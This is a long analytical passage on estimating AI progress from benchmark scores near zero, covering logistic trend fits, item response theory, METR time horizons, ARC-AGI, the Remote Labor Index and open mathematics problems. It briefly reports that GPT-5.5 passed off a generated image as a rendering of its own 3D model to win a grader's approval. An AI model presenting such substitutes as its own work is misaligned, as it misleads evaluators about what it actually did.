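An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, yet Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most forecasts are therefore good but some are very wrong, and the method gives no error bars to show which ones to distrust. But it is less likely to give false reassurance than the log-normal method, since it underestimated the worst query 34% of the time rather than 72%.

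Most of these tests used the probability of one specific sentence, which a tester can calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers and checked them for a keyword. They kept only substances for which none of 100 queries worked more than half the time, and the average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude. But 100 to 500 answers per query can only detect fairly large probabilities, so these estimates could miss by much less than estimates of the tiny probability of one exact sentence.

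The forecasts also assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones, and even a small change in wording can matter a lot. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to the model Phi-4, the most effective rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. They could still predict the worst case among unseen queries fairly well, but they split the reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both the test set and the set they were predicting.

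In principle, a forecaster could treat open problems like queries, using a system's chance of success on each of 100 problems to forecast its best chance among 10,000. This requires measuring the chance for each tested problem, which nobody can do when every attempt fails. Calculating the probability of one specific text doesn't help either, because nobody has the text of the solution. Even if a proof were known, its exact wording would be only one of a vast number of acceptable versions, so its probability would be far below the chance of solving the problem.

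### Partial credit

Many benchmarks give credit for partial progress. A partial score isn't a chance of success, though it seems more informative than a row of zeros. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a framework for testing agents on long tasks, gives each subtask a weight and keeps those weights separate from the chance of completing the whole task. Suppose a task has three equally weighted stages. An agent that always completes the first two and never the last scores 67%. An agent that completes all three one time in ten and otherwise none averages only 10%, even though it can do the task and the first agent can't.

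Partial results can set an upper limit on the chance of success if they measure a stage that the task requires. If an agent fails such a stage in all 100 attempts, its chance of completing that stage is below 3% with 95% confidence, and so is its chance of completing the whole task. On an open problem, however, nobody knows which stages are necessary until someone solves it. Mathematicians may believe that every proof needs a certain lemma, but an AI system may find a proof without it. Proving the lemma also doesn't show that the system is close to a full proof, since the remaining step may be much harder or impossible.

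Partial results are more useful for noticing improvement. Suppose the agent in the three-stage example doubles its chance of success at every stage. Its chance of completing the whole task rises eightfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000. Running the whole task 100 times before and after the improvement will most likely produce no successes either time, but running each stage 100 times before and after will show the total number of completed stages rising from about 14 to about 28.

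## Fitting a trend over time to counts near zero

Forecasting a benchmark score requires knowing both the current solve rate and how fast it is growing. At least two counts are needed before a record could show growth. On FrontierMath Erdős, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the 68 conjectures and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved two.

Analysts usually fit such data with a logistic model, in which the logarithm of the odds of success, called the logit, changes steadily with time t:

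ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bt.

The slope b is the growth rate. For 2 out of 68, the logit is ln(2/66), or −3.5. For 0 out of 68, it is minus infinity, so the best-fitting line is infinitely steep. Fitting software will keep raising the slope until it stops, then report a huge estimate with an even larger standard error.

An exact confidence interval is more informative. Let R be the newer model's solve rate divided by the older model's. When both rates are low, each success has a chance of R/(1 + R) of belonging to the newer model, so the chance that both do is

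(R/(1 + R))².

Setting this to 2.5% gives R = 0.19, the lower end of a 95% interval that has no upper end. The counts are therefore compatible with the newer model having only a fifth of the older model's solve rate. If the two models came out three months apart, the solve rate would be halving about every five weeks. Few people believe that GPT-6 Astra is worse at mathematics than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the reasons for doubting it come from other tests. (This and the other worked examples below are illustrations.)

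The same formula limits how strongly the counts can support growth. The newer model would get both successes a quarter of the time if the models were equally good, and every time if growth were infinite, so the likelihood ratio favouring any rate of growth over no growth is at most four to one.

### Getting a finite answer

One way to avoid an infinite slope is to add imaginary results to each model's record, as the beta priors did for a single solve rate.

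| Successes and failures added to each record | Ratio of odds, newer to older | Doubling time if the models are 13 weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | Zero |
| 0.1 of each | 22 | 3 weeks |
| 0.5 of each (Jeffreys) | 5.1 | 5.5 weeks |
| 1 of each (uniform) | 3.1 | 8 weeks |

The estimated ratio varies sevenfold among the finite answers, though none of them adds more than one imaginary success per model.

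Another way is to penalise steep slopes by subtracting a multiple of b² from the quantity the software maximises. This is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior centred on no growth. The estimated ratio is 2.0 if that prior has a standard deviation of 1 on the scale of ln R, and 17 if the standard deviation is 5.

A penalty can change estimates even when there is plenty of data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, mistakenly included one in its model of how success depends on task length. When METR removed the penalty in March 2026, its main estimates for recent models fell by up to 20% (METR, 2026), even though the fits used about 230 tasks, with several attempts at most of them. When the data contain only two successes in total, the penalty determines most of the estimate.

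### The bottom of an S-shaped curve

A solve rate can't grow exponentially for ever, because it can't exceed 100%. The logistic model turns into an S-shaped curve, which we can also write as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where k is the steepness and m is the midpoint, the date at which the solve rate reaches 50%. Well before the midpoint, the curve is almost the same as the exponential e^(k(t − m)).

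A single score near the floor determines only k(m − t), the product of the steepness and the time left to the midpoint. For a score of 3%, this product is 3.5, so the odds of success have to double about five times before the model family reaches 50%. That takes ten months if the odds double every two months and five years if they double every year, and the single score is consistent with both rates.

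A precise second score would determine both the steepness of the curve and its midpoint, but with scores of 0 and 2 out of 68, many combinations fit about equally well, from steep curves with a near midpoint to shallow ones with a distant midpoint. The starting level is also uncertain, because the exact interval for 2 out of 68 runs from 0.4% to 10.2%, which puts the midpoint three to eight doublings of the odds away. Even if a forecaster knew that the odds doubled every four months, the midpoint could be anywhere from one year to nearly three years away.

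Scores near zero also can't determine where the curve will level off. If some of the problems are impossible, the score levels off at a ceiling L below 100%, and near the floor the curve is about L × e^(k(t − m)). A lower ceiling with an earlier midpoint then gives the same early scores as a higher ceiling with a later one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-shaped curve to METR's trend. When the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

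### Steady growth that looks sudden

Suppose each new model tries the same 68 equally hard problems, and the odds of solving each one double every four months, without acceleration.

| Month | True solve rate | Expected number solved | Chance of solving none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 0.03 | 97% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 87% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 0.5 | 58% |
| 24 | 3.1% | 2 | 12% |
| 32 | 11% | 8 | 0.03% |
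| 40 | 34% | 23 | Almost zero |

About half the time, the first three models all score zero. Someone following the benchmark would then see no solved problems for 16 months, then roughly 2, 8 and 23, and could easily conclude that something had changed around month 20. The odds grew at the same rate throughout, but a whole-number count out of 68 can't show the difference between 0.05% and 0.8%.

Steady progress can also produce a real jump in the solve rate. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. If the error rate per step falls from 10% to 5%, the chance of a correct proof rises more than 200-fold, from 0.003% to 0.6%. Halving the error rate again, to 2.5%, raises the chance about 13-fold, to 8%, and a third halving raises it only 3.6-fold, to 28%. In this case the logistic model is wrong, and a growth rate measured around the first success would badly overstate later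 growth.

### What later successes add

The first success tells us little about growth because very different histories can lead up to it. Suppose the expected number of problems solved so far is

N(t) = A × 2^(t/d),

where d is the doubling time and A sets the level. If N has just reached 1, a doubling time of two months implies 64 solved problems a year from now, and a doubling time of two years implies 1.4. Either is possible with a suitable A, so the date of the first success alone says nothing about d.

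Later successes separate the two. N grows from 1 to 10 in log₂ 10 doublings, so the gap between the first and tenth successes should be about 3.3d. A one-year gap would suggest a doubling time of three to four months. But the first success may come early by luck. If successes arrive at random at this growing rate, the median gap is 3.8d, and 95% of gaps are between 1.6d and 8.5d.

It is better to estimate the doubling time, d, from all the success dates than from only the first and last. Successes become half as frequent with each doubling time before the latest one, so the average time from the earlier successes to the latest should be d/ln 2, or 1.44d. Multiplying that average by 0.69 gives an estimate of the doubling time. The precision depends only on the number of successes.

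| Successes so far | 95% interval for the doubling time, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | No estimate |
| 2 | 0.27 to 40 |
| 3 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 5 | 0.46 to 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.57 to 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.67 to 1.7 |

Two successes four months apart give an estimated doubling time of 2.8 months, with an interval from about three weeks to nine years. It takes around ten successes to estimate the doubling time to within a factor of about two.

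This estimate assumes that the record goes back indefinitely, but a benchmark of open problems has a limited record because the organisers leave out problems that somebody has already solved. If the benchmark is six months old, no success can be more than six months old, so the estimated doubling time can't exceed 4.2 months, however slow the real growth is. Successes that arrived at a constant rate would be about three months old on average, which would suggest a doubling time of about two months even though there was no growth. On a young benchmark, the useful test is whether the successes cluster near the present or are spread evenly over the time since it began.

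The calculation also assumes that the successes are independent and that all growth comes from the models, so a batch of related solutions or a rise in spending will distort the result.

### One scale for models and problems

Since the new benchmark says so little, forecasters look to others on which the same models have middling scores. The usual tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b on the same scale, and sets the chance of success at

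1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

In the Rasch model, an AI model has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* shows that when we divide one AI model's odds of solving a problem by another's, the difficulty cancels and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are their abilities. If the Rasch model holds, this ratio is the same for every problem, so we can measure it on easy problems and apply it to hard ones.

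We can try this with OpenProblemBench, the set of 82 open problems that AI judges graded. According to its two strictest judges, GPT-6 Astra solved nine and GPT-5.6 Sol solved five, so GPT-6 Astra's odds are 1.9 times higher. If we apply that factor to the average score on FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-5.6 Sol's solve rate there should be about 1.6%. A model with that rate has a 34% chance of solving none of the 68 problems, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero seems unsurprising.

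But the factor applies to individual problems, whose difficulty varies more than the averages show. GPT-6 Astra solved its two conjectures on every attempt, so its estimated chances on them are about 86% and 81%. Dividing the corresponding odds by 1.9 gives GPT-5.6 Sol chances of about 76% and 69%, and only a 7% chance of missing both. Either the gap between the models is wider than OpenProblemBench suggests, or a single number per model can't fully describe its ability. The borrowed factor is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.6 to 6.

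The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, and the predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))). Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index isn't tied to any outside unit. That lets it combine many benchmarks but makes a given number of points hard to interpret.

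This approach appeals to forecasters because older benchmarks have already shown how fast C is rising, and a first success on a new benchmark then helps them estimate D. But the new score's growth also depends on s, and two counts near zero don't determine s any better than they determined the slope over time. Forecasters therefore have to assume that s is similar to the slopes of other benchmarks.

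### How blunt a benchmark is near its floor

The index also makes it possible to think of a benchmark as a measuring instrument that works well only over part of its range. For n equally difficult problems, the standard error of a model's ability, measured in logits, is about

1/√(np(1 − p)).

The standard error of the log-odds is 0.24 for a model that scores 50% on 68 problems, or about a third of a doubling in the odds. For a model that scores 3%, it is 0.72, or about one doubling. A benchmark would need nearly 600 problems to measure the second model as precisely as 68 problems measure the first. A score of zero gives no lower limit on ability.

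If a model already has middling scores on several related benchmarks, a first success on a new one should therefore change an estimate of its general capability very little. The success mostly shows where the new benchmark lies on the scale.

### Hierarchical models

Hierarchical models assume that benchmarks are related but not identical, which is a weaker assumption than the common scale of item response theory. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a Bayesian version from the UK AI Security Institute, intended partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each. It uses partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for each evaluation towards the average of its group and moves estimates based on little data the most.

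In the simplest case, the pooled estimate is a weighted average, and the weight on the benchmark's own data is

τ²/(τ² + σ²),

where τ is how much true growth varies between benchmarks and σ is the standard error from this benchmark alone. Suppose that on similar benchmarks the odds typically double between one model and its successor, and that τ is 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. For 0 and 2 out of 68, adding half a success and half a failure to each record gives a ratio of 5.1 with σ = 1.56. The new data then get a weight of 9%, and the pooled estimate is a ratio of 2.2. With τ = 2 they get 62%, and the estimate is 3.6. (The formula assumes bell-shaped errors, which is crude for such small counts.)

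With τ = 0.5, the estimate comes almost entirely from the other benchmarks. That's reasonable if the new benchmark is similar to them, but the other benchmarks can only be used to estimate τ, not to check that similarity. If the true odds of success on the new benchmark don't change between models, the hierarchical estimate of the odds ratio will still be close to two, with a misleadingly narrow interval. The new benchmark's own data get less than half the weight until each model has solved about eight problems.

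### METR's time horizons

METR has the best-known way of following AI progress across tasks of very different difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon: the time that humans typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR asks skilled people to do each task, runs each model on it several times, and fits

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t),

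where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is item response theory with human time standing in for difficulty. A model that fails every long task still gets a horizon from its results on shorter ones, so the trend doesn't start from a row of zeros.

The latest update, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent analysis, estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. That interval assumes exponential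 growth, but the data fit other growth curves too.

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from the end of November, allowed for such errors. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler suspects there is one because METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people.

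To apply METR's trend to another benchmark, a forecaster also needs β, because doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a task by 2^β. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the odds double every 3.6 months when β is 1 and every 7.2 months when β is 0.5.

### The few tasks at the top

METR has had too few hard tasks, so strong models score near the ceiling instead of the floor. The suite it introduced in January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human completion times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). Moving to that suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

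A month later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that the model at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. It failed so few long tasks that the data barely constrained the upper end of the estimate. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task suite.

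A few tasks could change the estimate substantially. When METR left out the tasks whose text was public, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing five machine-learning tasks on which the model had done unusually well. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them.

Results on easy tasks also affected the estimated horizon. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better than the real one. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted logistic curve shallower, and a shallower curve predicts more success on long tasks. METR also found that giving all models the same slope predicted held-out results better than fitting a slope for each.

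This affects predictions of first successes. The original fit gave the model an 80% chance of success on tasks of a little over an hour, while the altered fit gave it the same chance on tasks of a little over two hours. Extended to a 200-hour task, the original curve gives about a 16% chance of success and the altered curve about 5%. That difference comes entirely from tasks shorter than 15 minutes. METR couldn't check either prediction because its longest task took less than 30 hours.

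Extending the curve also assumes that difficulty keeps rising with task length in the same way. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by letting the data determine the relationship between human time and difficulty for 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why longer tasks should follow a straight line either. Cotra suggests that difficulty may level off because month-long projects are often easier to divide into parts than day-long ones.

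### When the new benchmark measures something else

All these methods can fail if the new benchmark depends on an ability that the others don't measure. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a model that is strong in mathematics but weak in coding, so it beats a rival on some problems and loses on others. No single ability score can describe both results. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR ran into this problem when it tried to extend time horizons to video understanding, where the time a task takes humans was a poor guide to whether AI could do it.

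METR's November update includes tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on those. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A forecaster extending the trend from software tasks would probably have expected some successes.

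Borrowed estimates can be far off. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons that forecasters had inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies measured messier work than METR's self-contained tasks, so the comparison shows how wrong the inferred horizons could be for a different kind of task, not that they were wrong for METR's kind. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about a year and a half of progress.

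Lewis (2026) objects more generally, in *General capability*, that AI capability has no scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement. Without such a scale, we can't say that AI is improving exponentially or that one model was a big leap. Stanford AIMS Lab is more optimistic, because testers can run a model on the same problem many times, measure its chance of success, and check whether the chances fit a common scale. That check works well for problems a model solves 20% or 80% of the time. For problems it almost never solves, the check would take thousands of runs per problem, so for a benchmark with one or two successes the common scale remains an assumption.

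## What followed earlier first successes

Forecasters can infer little about growth from a first success alone, so it makes sense to check what happened on other hard benchmarks after systems first scored a few per cent. Scores rose quickly in three of the best-known cases.

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which a system must work out a rule from a few examples. Chollet and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, a result from the ARC Prize Foundation that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

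In March 2026 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which puts systems into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that the best frontier system at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard test setup, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

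The third benchmark is the Remote Labor Index, introduced in October 2025 (Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues, 2025). It gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

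We can compare the three on the logit (log-odds) scale by dividing the total rise by the number of months. (This and the other growth calculations below are illustrations.)

| Benchmark | First score | Latest score | Logits per month | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3%, May 2025 | 95.8%, November 2026 | 0.37 | 1.9 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1%, March 2026 | 79%, November 2026 | At least 0.74 | At most 0.9 months |
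| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 | 0.26 | 2.7 months |

The ARC-AGI-3 rate is a minimum because it assumes a starting score of 1%. Starting from 0.50% gives a rate of 0.83. ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how few actions a system needs, not just on the share of problems it solves, so the logit is only a rough measure for this benchmark.

The starting counts were small. The Remote Labor Index's 2.5% is six projects out of 240. ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set, which the foundation uses to test commercial models, has 120 tasks according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), so 3% is three or four of them. These small counts hardly affect the estimated growth rate, because the scores later rose so much. If o3 solved four tasks, the exact 95% interval for its true rate is 0.9% to 8.3%, but across that range the growth rate only varies from 0.31 to 0.43. Forecasters looking at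 a new benchmark don't yet have the much higher second score that makes this estimate stable.

### Jumps and changed test conditions

Of the three, ARC-AGI-2 comes closest to steady growth. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, with a score of 37.6%. That score implies growth of about 0.42 logits per month before that date and 0.33 after.

Leaked tasks could have inflated these scores, because the foundation has sent the semi-private tasks through AI companies' systems many times. The foundation's annual contest uses a separate private set and requires programs to run offline. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. That is 0.29 logits per month, somewhat slower than the rise in the semi-private scores but still very fast, so leakage can't explain most of that rise.

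Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was much less even. After launch, the foundation analysed 160 game runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and both models still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Then GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the start of September. The average gain of 0.74 logits per month describes neither the flat months nor the jump. A forecaster who fitted a trend to the spring scores would have predicted almost no progress.

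The jump also depended on how the foundation ran the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, which the foundation calls a provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, which also cost less. On the logit scale, that gap equals about 17 months of growth at ARC-AGI-2's rate, yet the foundation published both scores on the same day. Reasoning effort mattered too, since the model scored only 17.5% with the standard harness at the "low" setting.

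Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose slowly at first. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the first agent's 2.5%, and the record then rose to 4.17%, or ten projects, with Claude Opus 4.6. By July 2026 it was 15.8%, or 38 projects, with Claude Fable 5, but the testers had changed the setup. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes new agent software, a second agent that criticises the first one's work, and up to 24 hours per project. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other new models had $50.

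We can't tell how much of the rise from ten projects to 38 came from better models, because the older models' scores come from the earlier setup. Some of the rise must have come from better models, since the three new ones had broadly the same setup and scored between 6.3% and 15.8%. An incomplete run mattered less. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5's first published score was 16.1%, based on the 218 projects it had completed. If it had failed all of the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%.

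The choice of grader mattered far more. The Center for AI Safety calibrated an automated judge so that its overall score for earlier models matched the human judges' 3.3%. The automated judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.25%. Measured in logits, the growth from the earlier models to GPT-5.5 was nearly three times as large with the automated scores as with the human ones. A judge that is accurate for old models can therefore create a false trend when new models produce work that looks better than it is. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator in place of a rendering of its own crude 3D model.

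### Applying these rates to 2 out of 68

Suppose that GPT-6 Astra's 2 out of 68 on FrontierMath Erdős were the start of a similar rise. At a constant growth rate g in logits per month, a score that starts at p reaches 50% after

ln((1 − p)/p)/g

months. For 2 out of 68 the numerator is 3.5.

| Starting solve rate | At 0.26 logits per month | At 0.74 logits per month |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2% (upper limit) | 8 months | 3 months |
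| 2.9% (observed) | 13 months | 5 months |
| 0.4% (lower limit) | 21 months | 7 months |

The observed score gives a range of 5 to 13 months. Including the uncertainty in the starting rate widens this to about 3 to 21 months, or December 2026 to mid-2028.

Open problems may not follow a logistic curve at all, which is one reason this is not a forecast. People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, and a professional finished every project in the Remote Labor Index, so both benchmarks contain only tasks known to be possible. Nobody knows how far beyond current systems the hardest Erdős conjectures are. Doubling GPT-6 Astra's odds on each of the 56 conjectures it repeatedly failed to solve might add several solutions or none, depending on whether its chances are around one in a hundred or one in a million.

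The combined total reached 17 solved conjectures by 29 October, a faster rise than the top of the illustrated range, but this total can't confirm a growth rate for any one model or model family.

### Benchmarks that rose more slowly

The range of growth rates also comes from a biased sample. People remember these three benchmarks because their scores rose. Any score that goes from 2.5% to 40% within a year must grow by an average of at least 0.27 logits per month, so picking benchmarks that rose that much guarantees a high growth rate, whatever happened on the others. Adding FrontierMath Tier 4, on which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%, would make the sample larger but no less biased.

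ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, is a good counterexample. Its creator, François Chollet, wrote in his December 2024 announcement of o3's results that scores had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. If GPT-3's true rate was 0.5%, scores rose by about 0.05 logits per month. At that rate, going from 2 out of 68 to 50% would take nearly six years. But o3 scored 75.7% within a year of GPT-4o's release, far above the slow trend that had held for years.

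The resolved share of all Erdős problems has also risen more slowly than scores on the famous benchmarks. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 576 of 1,221 problems (47.2%) as resolved on 17 October 2026, up from 35.5% in the database's first snapshot. That is a rise of 0.49 logits, about what ARC-AGI-2 scores gained every six weeks. The comparison slightly understates AI's progress, because the starting share consists largely of problems that people had solved over decades, and the collection keeps growing. But the resolved share also includes new solutions by people, which makes AI's contribution look larger.

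On some tests, no model has succeeded yet. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's general capability index. These results could come at the start of a long flat stretch or within a month of a jump like GPT-6 Astra's.

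A fair test of the inference would follow every benchmark whose best score was below 5% on a given past date, including those people stopped running. We can't estimate the share of benchmarks that rise quickly from three fast risers and a few slow cases, but these cases do show that growth after a first success has varied at least tenfold, from about 0.05 to more than 0.7 logits per month.

### The most-studied open problems

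Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, avoids some of this bias by starting from a list that no AI company chose. With help from Claude Fable, he searched zbMATH Open, the main index of mathematical literature, and ranked open problems separately for each year since 1975 by how often papers mention them in titles and abstracts. Every problem on the list counts, whether or not anyone tried it with AI, so unreported failures can't distort the result.

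Binder measures progress with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an unsolved problem gets solved. He estimates it by dividing the number of problems solved by the number of problem-years, so five solutions among ten problems in one year would give a rate of 50% a year.

| Rank | Solved 1975–2025 | Rate per year | Solved since May 2026 | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% |
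| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% |

In six months, mathematicians and AI systems solved 32 of the top 100 problems, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

The historical rate, near 1% a year, agrees fairly well with an older estimate made by a different method. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that about half of the conjectures it sampled from Wikipedia were still open after 100 years, which corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.7% a year. AI Impacts warns of various biases, including that its sample contains only conjectures people still remember.

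At the recent rate of 95% a year, 61% of the top ten (1 − e^(−0.95)) would be solved within a year, rather than 95%, if the hazard stayed constant and nobody added new problems to the list. Binder also counts problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance, so the recent rates are for mathematics as a whole since AI became good at it, not for AI working alone.

Binder chose the starting date after the solutions had begun to arrive, which exaggerates the rate. The rate for the top 100 as a whole is about 61% a year when counted from late May. Counting from January 2026 instead, and assuming that nobody solved any of these problems between January and May, gives 35%. Counting from July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, gives 23% under the same assumption. Any solutions in the added months would raise these figures. The starting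 date can therefore change the estimate by a factor of two or three, but even the lowest figure is about twenty times the historical rate.

A standard test for differences among the four bands gives a p-value of about 0.4, so the data are compatible with rank having no effect. The top ten problems appear to have been solved fastest, but that is based on only five solutions. Of all 300 problems, 95 (32%) were solved. If every problem had that same chance, at least five of the top ten would be solved about 18% of the time. Ranks 11 to 30 had unusually few solutions, four out of 20, but four or fewer would be about as likely under the same assumption.

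The similar solve rates are surprising if famous problems are harder, but the ranking measures how much mathematicians write about a problem, which depends on its usefulness and fashion as well as its difficulty. Binder also suggests that AI companies may have put more effort into the most famous problems, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes. If so, famous problems could be harder even though the solve rates are similar.

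The calculation also treats the 95 solutions as independent, although some results in OpenAI's October release relied on others. When solutions arrive in batches, the true uncertainty is larger than the calculation suggests, especially for a forecast of the next six months. If the easier problems have already been solved, the rate of new solutions could drop even if AI keeps improving.

### What a reader could have inferred in March 2026

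The hypergraph solution in March 2026 showed little more than that AI could solve some open research problems and was getting better at this one. Epoch AI had said when it launched the benchmark that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved, so the result fitted its expectations.

The solution was also some evidence that AI could solve open problems faster than the historical rate of 1% a year. At that rate, the expected number of solutions to 15 problems in three months would be about 0.04. But Brian estimated that few people had seriously tried his problem, so it was a poor guide to problems that hundreds of mathematicians had worked on for decades.

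Progress on the benchmark itself was then slow. According to the Metaculus question, AI had still solved at most one problem at the start of May. After five months, it had solved at least two of the 15 problems from March, counting the hypergraph problem, which Epoch AI later removed, and the Hadamard matrix problem, solved in August. The slowest growth rate in the illustration above, 0.26 logits per month starting from 1 out of 15, would have given about three by then.

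Outside the benchmark, progress was much faster. By July, Epoch AI was calling AI's contributions to research mathematics "highly significant", citing the unit distance problem. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that a Claude model had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI's ten results followed in August and its 372 in October. On 20 November, Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis.

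Dismissing the first success as a fluke because of the quiet months after March would have been roughly right for the 15 problems but badly wrong for mathematics as a whole. The Riemann hypothesis was solved within eight months, though one solution to a "moderately interesting" combinatorics problem had given very little reason to expect that.

Early successes also misled people about the kinds of mathematics AI could do. The March solution was an explicit construction, and in August some people speculated that language models were especially good at finding counterexamples. By December there were far more solutions to examine, and Binder found that explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results in his top 300, compared with a quarter of the problems people had solved over the previous decade.

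## How far one milestone should move a forecast

To decide how much a forecast should change after a first success, compare two probabilities: the chance of that success if AI is good at such problems, and the chance if it isn't. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 0.25.

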